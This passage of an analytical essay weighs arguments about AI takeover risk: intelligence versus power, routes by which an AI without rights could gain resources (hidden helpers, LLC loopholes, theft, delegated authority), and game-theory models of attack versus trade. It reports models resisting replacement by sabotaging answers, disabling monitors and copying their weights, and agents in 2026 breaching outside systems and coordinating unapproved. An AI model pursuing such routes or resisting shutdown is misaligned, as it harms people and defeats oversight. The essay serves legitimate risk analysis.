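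Anthropic has counted about 30,000 agents running at once, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. The count is close to the last row of the table above, but only by coincidence. These agents are not the human-level workers in Karnofsky's argument, and the hardware may be able to run more agents than are in use at any one moment.

### Intelligence and power

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) make a biological version of Kraus's objection that intelligence is not the same as power. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no example that doesn't involve humans, and they give a counterexample. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them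 presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI currently does none of these, and it depends on people for its energy and chips.

People often use the rhinoceros to argue that intelligence brings power. A rhinoceros would win a fight with any unarmed human, yet people have driven rhinoceroses close to extinction, largely to sell their horns. The Devonian plants show that a species can be deadly without intelligence, but not that a huge advantage in intelligence would fail to produce power. Humans are the only species that has ever had such an advantage.

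The rhinoceros example gives the superiority premise less support than it might seem to, because hunters rely on rifles, trucks and an international trade in horn that no single hunter invented. For most of our history, humans had much the same brains as now and lived alongside rhinoceroses, but were little threat to them. Barak and Edelman think our ability to pass on knowledge separates us from chimpanzees more than individual intelligence does. AI systems may well be good at this too. They can read much of what humanity has written, and Grace's best guess is that they would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. But unlike the rhinoceroses, which had no rifles, people already possess and control the knowledge and machinery that a new AI system would start with access to.

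Grace also looks at differences among people, where greater intelligence seems to bring only modest advantages. Somebody with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than somebody of average IQ, and elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people who elect them. The best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, enough for the better player to win practically every game. Grace therefore doubts the objection that humans are too alike in ability for these comparisons to reveal anything about a much larger gap. People can differ enormously in a mental skill without the more skilled ones taking control. However, clever people live under laws, share most of their neighbours' values and cannot copy themselves, so a misaligned superintelligence would have fewer reasons to hold back.

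*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies more directly to Richards and colleagues. A superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion as well as science, so it would probably find ways to get resources without anybody's help. This is a good reason to expect it to gain power over time, but not to assume that it would have more resources than everyone else combined.

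### The limits of prediction

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many kinds of technical work, but argue that its advantage shrinks as plans get longer. They compare this to weather forecasting. Over a few days, a forecast made with a lot of computing easily beats a rule of thumb. Further ahead, small uncertainties grow until the best forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Companies and countries are similarly unpredictable because they involve many people reacting to each other. A superintelligent engineer would therefore be a huge improvement on a human one, but a superintelligent chief executive would be a much smaller improvement, if any.

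Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, but earned only a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%, around 3 standard deviations above average.

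These figures are weak evidence. In the same data, the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees score about 0.4 and the heads of those with 25 to 249 score about 0.6, so scores rise with company size. An army test also doesn't measure experience or judgement, and no Swedish executive is as far beyond other people as a superintelligence would be.

The comparison with weather is the stronger part of the argument, but it leaves out two things. First, if nobody can see far ahead, the advantage goes to whoever notices changes first and responds fastest, and a system that thinks quickly in many copies would be very good at this. Second, money, machines and knowledge accumulate, whereas the weather returns to its seasonal average, so a system that gains a little every week does not need to predict the next decade. The objection is much stronger against scenarios in which every step of an AI's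 elaborate, secret plan succeeds over several years.

METR's results do not refute Barak and Edelman, who count writing a piece of software as a short-term goal because somebody can judge the product as soon as it exists. By "long-term" they mean something like running a company for a decade, which no test of a few hours or days can measure.

### Experiments and adoption

Changing the world takes more than thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it, such as an AI code editor, and from the spread of those products. Each stage moves at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption trails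 technical ability by decades where mistakes are costly or dangerous. They also consider benchmark scores a poor guide to economic effects.

Experiments impose a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the time a project takes is thinking, that the rest is waiting for cells to grow or metal to cool, and that an AI thinks $s$ times faster than people do. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

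$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes 80% of a project's time and an AI thinks a thousand times faster, the project goes only about five times faster, and making the AI a million times faster hardly changes that. Better thinking could help more than faster thinking, because a good scientist needs fewer experiments, and some experiments can be simulated. Many copies of the AI could also run experiments in parallel, if they had the laboratories.

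Slow adoption is less of a limit. Much of the delay comes from regulators, habits and caution, and a misaligned superintelligence would not wait for approval before using its own inventions. Slow adoption would still keep it from running much of the economy, and so reduce the resources it could use.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. AI research is the most favourable case for such a loop because its experiments run on computers rather than on cells or metal, though they use a lot of computing power. Barak and Edelman suggest that performance may depend on computing power and data in a fixed way, in which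 case a system that rewrote its own code would soon see diminishing returns. That may underestimate the gains from better code, since better methods have repeatedly cut the computing needed for a given result. But as Grace says, technology already helps to improve technology, and a feedback loop can run at any speed. A confident prediction of doom therefore needs evidence that AI's self-improvement would be fast.

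### People with AI tools

By the time a superintelligence exists, people will have better tools than they have today. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art, which would be much faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and Barak and Edelman build their case on this comparison. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other staffed entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have an overwhelming advantage. They say the premise of superiority holds only if AI systems with long-term goals are far more useful in several key fields than people could be with AI systems that have only short-term goals.

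The history of chess is discouraging here. Barak and Edelman themselves mention in a footnote that teams of humans and programs used to beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans no longer had anything to contribute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also brings up the history of chess.

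People may remain useful for longer outside chess, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman point out that physicists took a very long time to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If a tool can explain its work, people can use results they could never have produced, provided the tool is not working against them. But checking takes time. Grace expects agents to have their biggest advantage over people with tools in rapid interactions and fast-changing strategic situations, and a much smaller one in large, slow tasks such as advanced science. People with good tools might therefore keep pace with a superintelligence in research for years, but still lose a conflict that moved too fast for them to check their tools' advice.

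## How could a system with no rights, money or body gain power?

The copies in Karnofsky's argument run on a company's computers and legally belong to that company. The starting-position premise is that a system with no rights, money or body could still gain real resources and force.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe what ownership means for an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's. The company's leaders have the legal right to decide what happens to it. They also have a commercial reason to get rid of it, because an AI whose goals overlap with theirs by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. They can switch it off or retrain it, and retraining may be just as bad for the system's plans, since the retrained system may no longer have the old goal.

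Salib and Goldstein consider contracts with AI systems unenforceable at best, so a person who makes a deal with one today can break it freely. But people can already make binding deals through an AI. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that software concludes trades and negotiates contracts for people, and that the law upholds these deals by treating the program as an extension of its user rather than as a person. So an AI system can already do a lot of business, as long as somebody with legal standing is behind it.

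### The law on AI personhood

Legislatures could change this. Companies are legal persons, and Chesterman lists other examples, including temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons too, but that none has to and, for now, none should. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Chesterman objects that a manufacturer could then tell victims to seek compensation from a machine that owns nothing.

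Several American states have instead denied AI legal personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, the bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot staff. The resulting section, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, but does not affect existing companies. North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and defined personhood to include the kind of rights that companies have. In April 2026, Tennessee adopted a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

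*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022, of which only those four have passed. Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for one in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). It seems to have stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law about AI in schools as one of the state's only AI regulations. The sponsor of a similar bill in Ohio also chairs the committee that handles AI, and he said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

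These statutes take no rights from AI systems, which had none, so any effect they have will be in the future. They apply only within their own states, and a later legislature can repeal them, although The Regulatory Review complains that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date. A court challenge to Utah's is pending. Chesterman expects that if one country gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, others would probably recognise it, so a system might need only one willing government to gain legal standing.

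Liability laws probably do more to limit an AI's starting position, because they give owners a reason to watch what their systems do. In 2025 California barred developers from claiming as a defense in court that their AI had acted autonomously (Random Length News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025). A Kentucky legislator wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

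### What the lack of rights costs

An AI that made a fortune by trading would have to keep it in somebody else's name. That person could take the money, and the AI could not sue. The AI's owner could claim the profits, or a court could freeze the account. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because whoever knows the secret key controls the coins, and the network does not check whether the holder is a person. But most of what an AI would want to buy, such as chips, electricity and laboratory work, comes from businesses. A server it had paid for would sit in a building that people could enter.

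Each purchase or hire therefore needs a person or a company in between, and any of them might become suspicious. Suppose that each one has a probability $q$ of noticing something wrong and reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ of them all let it pass is

$$P = (1-q)^n$$

If each dealing has a 1% chance of being reported, the system has a 37% chance of getting through 100 dealings without a report, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. If the chance of a report is 0.1% per dealing, the system has about a 61% chance of getting through 500. These values are invented, but they show that a system that needs hundreds of helpers has to be extremely good at seeming ordinary. But many reports lead nowhere, and a superintelligence might need only a few helpers whom it used repeatedly.

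A system that left its owner's computers would also lose much of the advantage of running many copies. If it had to rent hardware at a dollar an hour per copy (another invented figure), running 290,000 copies, the earlier estimate for one training run, would cost about $2.5 billion a year. It could start with far fewer copies and grow, but at first it would be much weaker than the system its owner had been running.

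### Acting through people

An AI without a body can still get people to do physical work for it. In his essay on AI defeating humanity, Karnofsky suggested that AI systems could win human allies through manipulation, blackmail, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. Many people could also work for an AI without knowing it, since plenty already take paid work from clients they have never met.

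Deceived helpers are best for small jobs that make sense on their own, such as accepting a parcel or renting a room. A large project usually needs somebody who can see how the jobs fit together, and that person is likely to ask questions. Willing helpers can do more, but they also know more about the project, and the system can't hold them to a contract. Criminal gangs can't enforce their contracts in court either, yet some have lasted for generations by relying on violence, family ties and long reputations. A new AI system would have to find substitutes for these.

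An AI might also use people to gain the rights it lacks. *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, an essay on a personal website, suggests test cases, lobbying and ghostwritten legal briefs. For the essay, three AI models from 2024 and 2025 described how they would pursue legal recognition. All three sought full legal personhood, then judged one another's plans too ambitious, and eventually agreed on a strategy and drafted a court petition. This is some evidence that AI systems can prepare the paperwork, but they did it because somebody asked them to. A lawyer would still have to file the petition, and a judge would have to accept it.

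### Acting through companies

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that an AI might not need any new rights, because company law may already let software control a company. His *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners, known as members, can largely write their own rules. The method goes roughly like this:

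1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the company continues with no members.

The company can own property, make contracts and sue, and the program makes the company's decisions. The model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies could avoid it by each being the other's only member.

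Other lawyers disagreed about whether this works. Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept his reading. Lynn LoPucki thought in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern was right and found this alarming, partly because governments compete to attract company registrations, so if one closed the loophole, it would still be open elsewhere.

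The state bans on AI personhood largely leave this route open, because the legal person would be the company, not the program. According to *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, Wyoming, Vermont, Tennessee and Utah all let organisations that run on blockchain software register as companies. Such organisations normally have human members, who vote through the software. Tennessee and Utah are also two of the four states that deny personhood to AI. A bill in Ohio would go further than the existing bans. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would prohibit legal personhood for AI, and according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), it would also keep AI systems out of decision-making roles in companies.

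Bayern's loophole may not matter much in practice. An ordinary company with a human director who always follows an AI's advice gets nearly the same result, and nobody doubts that it is legal. Either company still needs a bank that will take its money and customers who want what it sells, and a court can freeze its assets. The ordinary company also needs its director to keep following the advice.

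### Crime and the incidents of 2026

An AI system does not need legal rights to steal. The threat of punishment would do little to deter a misaligned AI because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, it already expects its owner to switch it off. To succeed, the system would have to take money or computers that belong to someone else, then keep and use them while the owners and the police look for it.

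In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without authorisation. The largest case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

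Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. It made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic later halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

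The UK's AI Security Institute looked for similar behaviour in a simulation. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

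AI agents have already crossed boundaries their developers meant to enforce, and they can do so without any plan to take over the world. Hundreds of the OpenAI agents also worked together without anyone telling them to, which makes the coordination Karnofsky assumed more believable. But these were hacking tests in which developers had set the agents to attack something, and Anthropic had set its tests up wrongly.

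The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI could keep resources. An agent that breaks into a computer can use it until the owner notices, and the figures above count break-ins, not money or hardware that agents kept. Still, nine days is a long time for software that works around the clock, and a system trying to stay hidden might have had longer.

### The story of Sable

The fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is called Sable, and it uses most of these routes. An invented company, Galvanic, sets it to work on hard mathematical problems with a huge amount of computing power. Sable is no match for the whole world at this point, so it needs resources before it can act openly. At each step Yudkowsky and Soares assume that something goes right for it:

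| What happens | What the story takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Sable makes plans against its makers while it works on the mathematics | Galvanic does not spot the plans, and further training does not remove them |
| A copy of Sable gets onto computers that Galvanic does not control | Nobody finds the copy and shuts it down |
| It gets money online | It can keep the money and spend it |
| It recruits people, some of whom don't know that it is an AI | Nobody exposes it in time |
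| It has a dangerous disease made and released | The design works, and nobody traces it back to Sable |
| The survivors rely on AI for treatments and labour, and provide more hardware and robots | People turn to AI for help instead of turning against it |

None of these assumptions is absurd. The 2026 incidents make the escape look more plausible than it did when the book came out, and fraudsters recruit strangers online every day. But nearly every row depends on people failing to notice or failing to act in time. A different story would depend on this too, because any escaped system too weak to win openly has to stay hidden while it gathers resources.

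In the last row, unlike the others, people give AI what it needs voluntarily. A system that people trusted from the start could skip the earlier steps.

### Authority that owners hand over

A company that trusts its AI might let it manage bank accounts, place orders, hire staff and run machinery. The AI would have no rights of its own, but it could use the company's, and its contracts would be valid because the company stood behind them. Suppliers would have no reason to be suspicious, since their customer would be a well-known business. Because the AI would not have to escape, it would keep the hardware, electricity and technicians that an escaped copy would lose.

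This kind of arrangement has a precedent in Roman law. Slaves were property and had no legal personality, but a master could let a slave manage a fund known as a *peculium*. Chesterman mentions scholars who have compared this with AI, because the slave could act as more than a mere agent without having legal personality. The fund still belonged to the master, who could take it back.

This may be the strongest route. Each of the others involves something that would alarm people if they found out, whereas here they would see a product that works well. Owners also have good reasons to keep extending the system's authority. Checking everything it does is slow and expensive, and a company that insists on checking may lose business to one that doesn't.

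The system would still have to behave well, or seem to, for as long as people could easily take its authority away. One bad incident could set it back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A superintelligence would presumably hide such behaviour better, but the case shows that a developer will sometimes give up revenue when it stops trusting a model.

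The authority people give AI would also have to add up to enough to overpower the world. An AI that runs one company has at most that company's power, and even the largest company is not that powerful. Many companies and governments would have to rely on the same system, or on systems that were secretly cooperating, and some would have to put these systems in charge of weapons or power grids as well as budgets. Liability laws like California's discourage this, since an owner who is liable for everything an AI does will be slower to let it act unsupervised.

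Finally, owners would have to lose the ability to take the authority back. This could happen without a fight or a change in the law. If the world became too complex for people to steer, as Bales imagines, a company would still have the legal right to switch off its AI, but the company might not survive doing so.

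## Would it gain more by seizing power than by trading with people?

An AI that people trust with a company's money and machinery already has a lot of power, and could lose it all by attacking them. The premise about motive is that a misaligned superintelligence would still gain more by seizing power than by complying or trading with people.

The usual argument for this premise relies on instrumental convergence. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung give it roughly as follows:

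1. Power and resources make it easier to achieve most final goals.
2. An AI that dominated humanity could pursue its goal whether people liked it or not, and nobody could interfere.
3. So an AI with almost any final goal has a reason to disempower humanity.
4. A sufficiently intelligent AI would be able to do so.
5. So it will.

The argument has a gap between its third step and its fifth. Anyone who wants money has a reason to rob a bank, but most people get a job instead, because robbery is risky and a job pays well enough. Whether an AI would seize power likewise depends on how much it could get peacefully and how much it could lose by trying.

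Some experiments suggest that AI systems resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them, and tried to copy what they took to be their own parameters to another server. But the researchers deliberately set up these conflicts, and a model that is about to be replaced has little to lose. Copying itself to another server is also much less ambitious than fighting eight billion people. The studies are decent evidence that AI systems will try to survive, but much weaker evidence that they will try to take total control.

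### Is total control worth a fight?

The philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that extreme power is often no more useful than moderate power. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on what would happen otherwise. A system whose goal is to prove a theorem needs computers, but it already has the ones it runs on, even if it doesn't take over the world. A takeover would also take effort and resources, and working directly on the theorem might well achieve more.

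Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover would take little effort for a system that was far enough ahead of us. The benefits would be large, because even a small reduction in the chance that people destroy the system or change its goals would be valuable. A very capable system could also work on its goal and gain power at the same time, just as people look after their health in other ways even though water may be their most urgent need.

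They also distinguish open-ended goals from closed-ended ones. "Have fun tonight" is closed-ended, since it concerns one person and one evening. "Maximize pleasure" is open-ended, since it has no limits in time or space, so an AI pursuing it could always use more resources. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let total control be worth 1 to the system, a failed attempt 0, and the best peaceful alternative $c$. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the system gains by trying when

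$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 > c, \quad \text{that is, when } p > c$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system could get 1% of the world's resources peacefully. If its goal is closed-ended and having 1% is 98% as good for it as having everything, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 98%. If its goal is open-ended and twice the resources are worth twice as much, any chance above 1% is enough. A system practically certain to win would attack in both cases, so closed-ended goals mainly protect people from systems that might lose.

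It is hard to say how common open-ended goals would be. A company might want a system that never stops looking for ways to raise profits, but most of what people ask AI to do has an end point, like fixing a bug or booking a flight. Since we are assuming the system is misaligned, its makers' intentions are only a rough guide to its goals.

A system might also not maximize anything. In one common kind of trial-and-error training, a system learns which actions bring rewards in which situations, which may leave it with competing habits instead of a single goal. It could then be ruthless in one setting and indifferent to power in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this training can still produce a system that plans, that planning is too useful for a highly capable system to lack, and that a planner will notice the uses of power. Even habits can favour seizing power, since many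 people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so safely, whether or not they have one overriding aim. But the two philosophers concede that systems with closed-ended goals, or with habits instead of a consistent goal, may be less drawn to extreme power, and that researchers have yet to test this in complex environments.

As a fallback, they argue that if superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth, we would be right to worry even if all our theories about their goals had failed. That is true, and it is a good reason not to build a superintelligent system carelessly, but it does not show that the aliens would gain by attacking.

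A system has much more reason to attack if it expects people to switch it off. The value of the peaceful alternative, $c$, is then close to zero, so almost any chance of success is worth taking, even for a system with a modest, closed-ended goal.

### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game between two players, humans and AIs, in which each can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. The AIs are assumed to be misaligned, able to reason about what people will do, and of "moderate power", meaning they have some chance of defeating humanity but could also lose.

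In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first and the humans' second. Higher is better.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The numbers reflect four assumptions: a successful attacker gets the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what there is to win, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. The reasoning then goes like this:

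1. The AIs' owner would like to replace them with better-aligned systems, and the law allows it.
2. The AIs expect this. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back.
3. If people unexpectedly leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So attacking is better for the AIs whatever people do.
4. People can work this out, and they face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for them too.
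5. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Game theorists call this kind of conflict between humans and AIs a prisoner's dilemma. A limited attack does not help, because an AI that killed only the executive about to switch it off would still face everyone else. Each side therefore has a reason to launch an attack the other cannot recover from. The company that owns the AIs also has a weak incentive to be careful, since it gets the benefit of replacing the AIs while all of humanity shares the risk that they fight back.

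The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If a surprise attack would destroy so many chip factories and power stations that the winner ended up with less than 3,000, a side that expected peace would do better to stay peaceful too. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also acknowledge that humanity's greater resources could change the AIs' payoffs. An AI in a company's data centre starts with far less than humanity has, so treating the two as equals may exaggerate the temptation to attack.

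### Why a right against shutdown is not enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid owners from deleting or retraining their AI systems. Owners could still make the systems work for them nearly all the time, so in the new game humans can either exploit the AIs or ignore them, and the AIs can either attack or obey.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
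| **AIs obey** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. This peace depends on the exploitation. If people left the AIs alone, the AIs would gain by attacking, because they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

The peace is also fragile. Suppose that people would get $T$ by attacking an AI that does not fight back, and that the new right transfers an amount $t$ from people to the AI. The AI obeys only if $t > 1{,}000$. People go on exploiting it only if $T - t > 3{,}000$, and if they stop, it attacks. Both conditions can hold only if

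$$T > 4{,}000$$

In the first table $T$ is 5,000, which leaves some room. Salib and Goldstein show that at 3,999 there is none, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true of any value of $T$ between 3,000 and 4,000. Unless somebody can measure these payoffs accurately, nobody can know whether such a right would keep the peace.

The AI would also have to believe that the right will last. Every benefit the right gives the AI takes something from people, so they will always be tempted to repeal it, and an AI that expects them to do so faces the first game again. The temptation is greater if people think AI is getting stronger, because they may want to break the promise while they can still win.

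### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the private law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it if either side broke it. The rights are meant for ordinary business deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides end up better off.

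In the model each deal is worth 3 to each side, and either side can attack at any time, which ends the trading. A side that keeps trading has more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, so the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Attacking is no longer better if the other side stays peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so mistrust alone could start a war. This is partly why the two scholars would grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous. People could then show that they meant to trade, because they would be choosing it while they could still dominate the AIs.

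The argument depends heavily on how long both sides expect trade to last. The model ignores discounting, the practice of counting future gains for less than present ones, and a footnote adds that including it would in general only mean that more deals were needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth $\delta$ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth

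$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. A chance that trade will break down has the same effect as a discount, so with these payoffs, a risk of more than 0.06% per deal makes attacking worth more than any amount of trade. Larger deals would make the peace sturdier. A known end date would be a serious problem, because each side would have a reason to attack just before it, and then just before the other side expected it to. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires trade with no fixed end.

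The comparison in the table is also unequal because traders earn something from every deal for as long as they trade, while the winner of a war gets 5,000 and nothing afterward. A victorious AI would presumably go on producing things. If it could earn 3 a round by itself, it would have that income as well as the 5,000. Trade would then be better for it only if people added more than they used up, or if its losses from the war would be too great.

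There is evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 survey found that about twice as many studies linked international trade with peace as found the opposite. But all this evidence concerns groups of people with similar abilities, where neither side could manufacture a cheaper replacement for the other.

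One of their own historical examples is less encouraging. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. This damaged trade and left Portugal as a whole worse off, but the Inquisition gained. The two-player model leaves out this kind of conflict within a side. A single company or group of AI systems could likewise start a fight that was bad for nearly everyone else.

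### What people could sell

People could still have something to offer a system that is better than they are at everything, because trade depends on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than the other party would. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could repair its own servers better than people can, but then it would have less computing power for finding primes.

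Here is the idea with invented numbers:

| | Primes found in an hour | Or servers repaired in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1,000 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 2 |

The chip is better at both tasks, but it could find 100 primes in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could find only half a prime in the time they take. If the AI pays the person the equivalent of 40 primes per repair, it gains 60 primes each time and the person makes a large profit. A more capable AI would pay the person more. If the chip found 10,000 primes an hour and was no better at repairs, the AI would gain by paying anything up to 1,000 primes per repair.

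But people's gain from trade may not cover their food, even though in economic theory both sides do better by trading than by not trading. In the table, the AI would pay at most 200 primes for an hour of somebody's work, since that is what two repairs save it. Suppose the land and energy needed to support the worker for that hour could instead run machinery that finds 300 primes. The worker would still have a comparative advantage in repairs, but couldn't earn enough to live on.

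Salib and Goldstein say the answer depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it has a strong reason to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of advanced chips, which people can live without, it can hire people and pay them with energy and medical discoveries. They suggest that a very powerful AI could end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. Its main constraint might then be chips.

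This might hold for years or even decades, but it looks optimistic in the long run. An AI that was short of chips would build more chip factories, and running the new chips would take more energy. If its goal was open-ended, it would keep building until energy or land was scarce again.

The usual warning against relying on trade is what happened to horses. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. They could pull as well as before, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The comparison is limited because horses owned nothing and could not vote, whereas people would start out owning nearly all the land.

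### Replacing the trading partners

Nate Soares objects that a capable enough AI would replace its trading partners with better ones. Comparative advantage describes how a given set of traders should divide the work, assuming they all continue to exist. In the example, the AI might take the resources that support one repair worker and use them to build and run a robot that makes twenty repairs an hour. If a cheap chip that is useless for finding primes could control the robot, the AI would lose nothing by switching.

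The objection is right that comparative advantage alone cannot protect people from a superintelligence. But the AI would need robots that can do all the work it depends on, and it would have to get resources that belong to people. It could buy those resources or take them, and taking them makes sense only if it would lose less in the fight than it would spend on buying them.

Suppose that a war between the AI and humanity would destroy a fraction $d$ of all resources, and that the AI would win with probability $p$, with the winner taking whatever is left. The AI's expected share is $p(1-d)$ and humanity's is $(1-p)(1-d)$. These add up to $1-d$, so as long as war destroys anything, both sides should prefer some peaceful division. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20% and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain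 over.

With a superintelligence, the split would be less even. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of everything, it could expect to get about 98% by fighting, and humanity could expect about 1%. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with less than 2%. The AI would also have to keep its word after people had handed over the rest, when it would lose even less by attacking.

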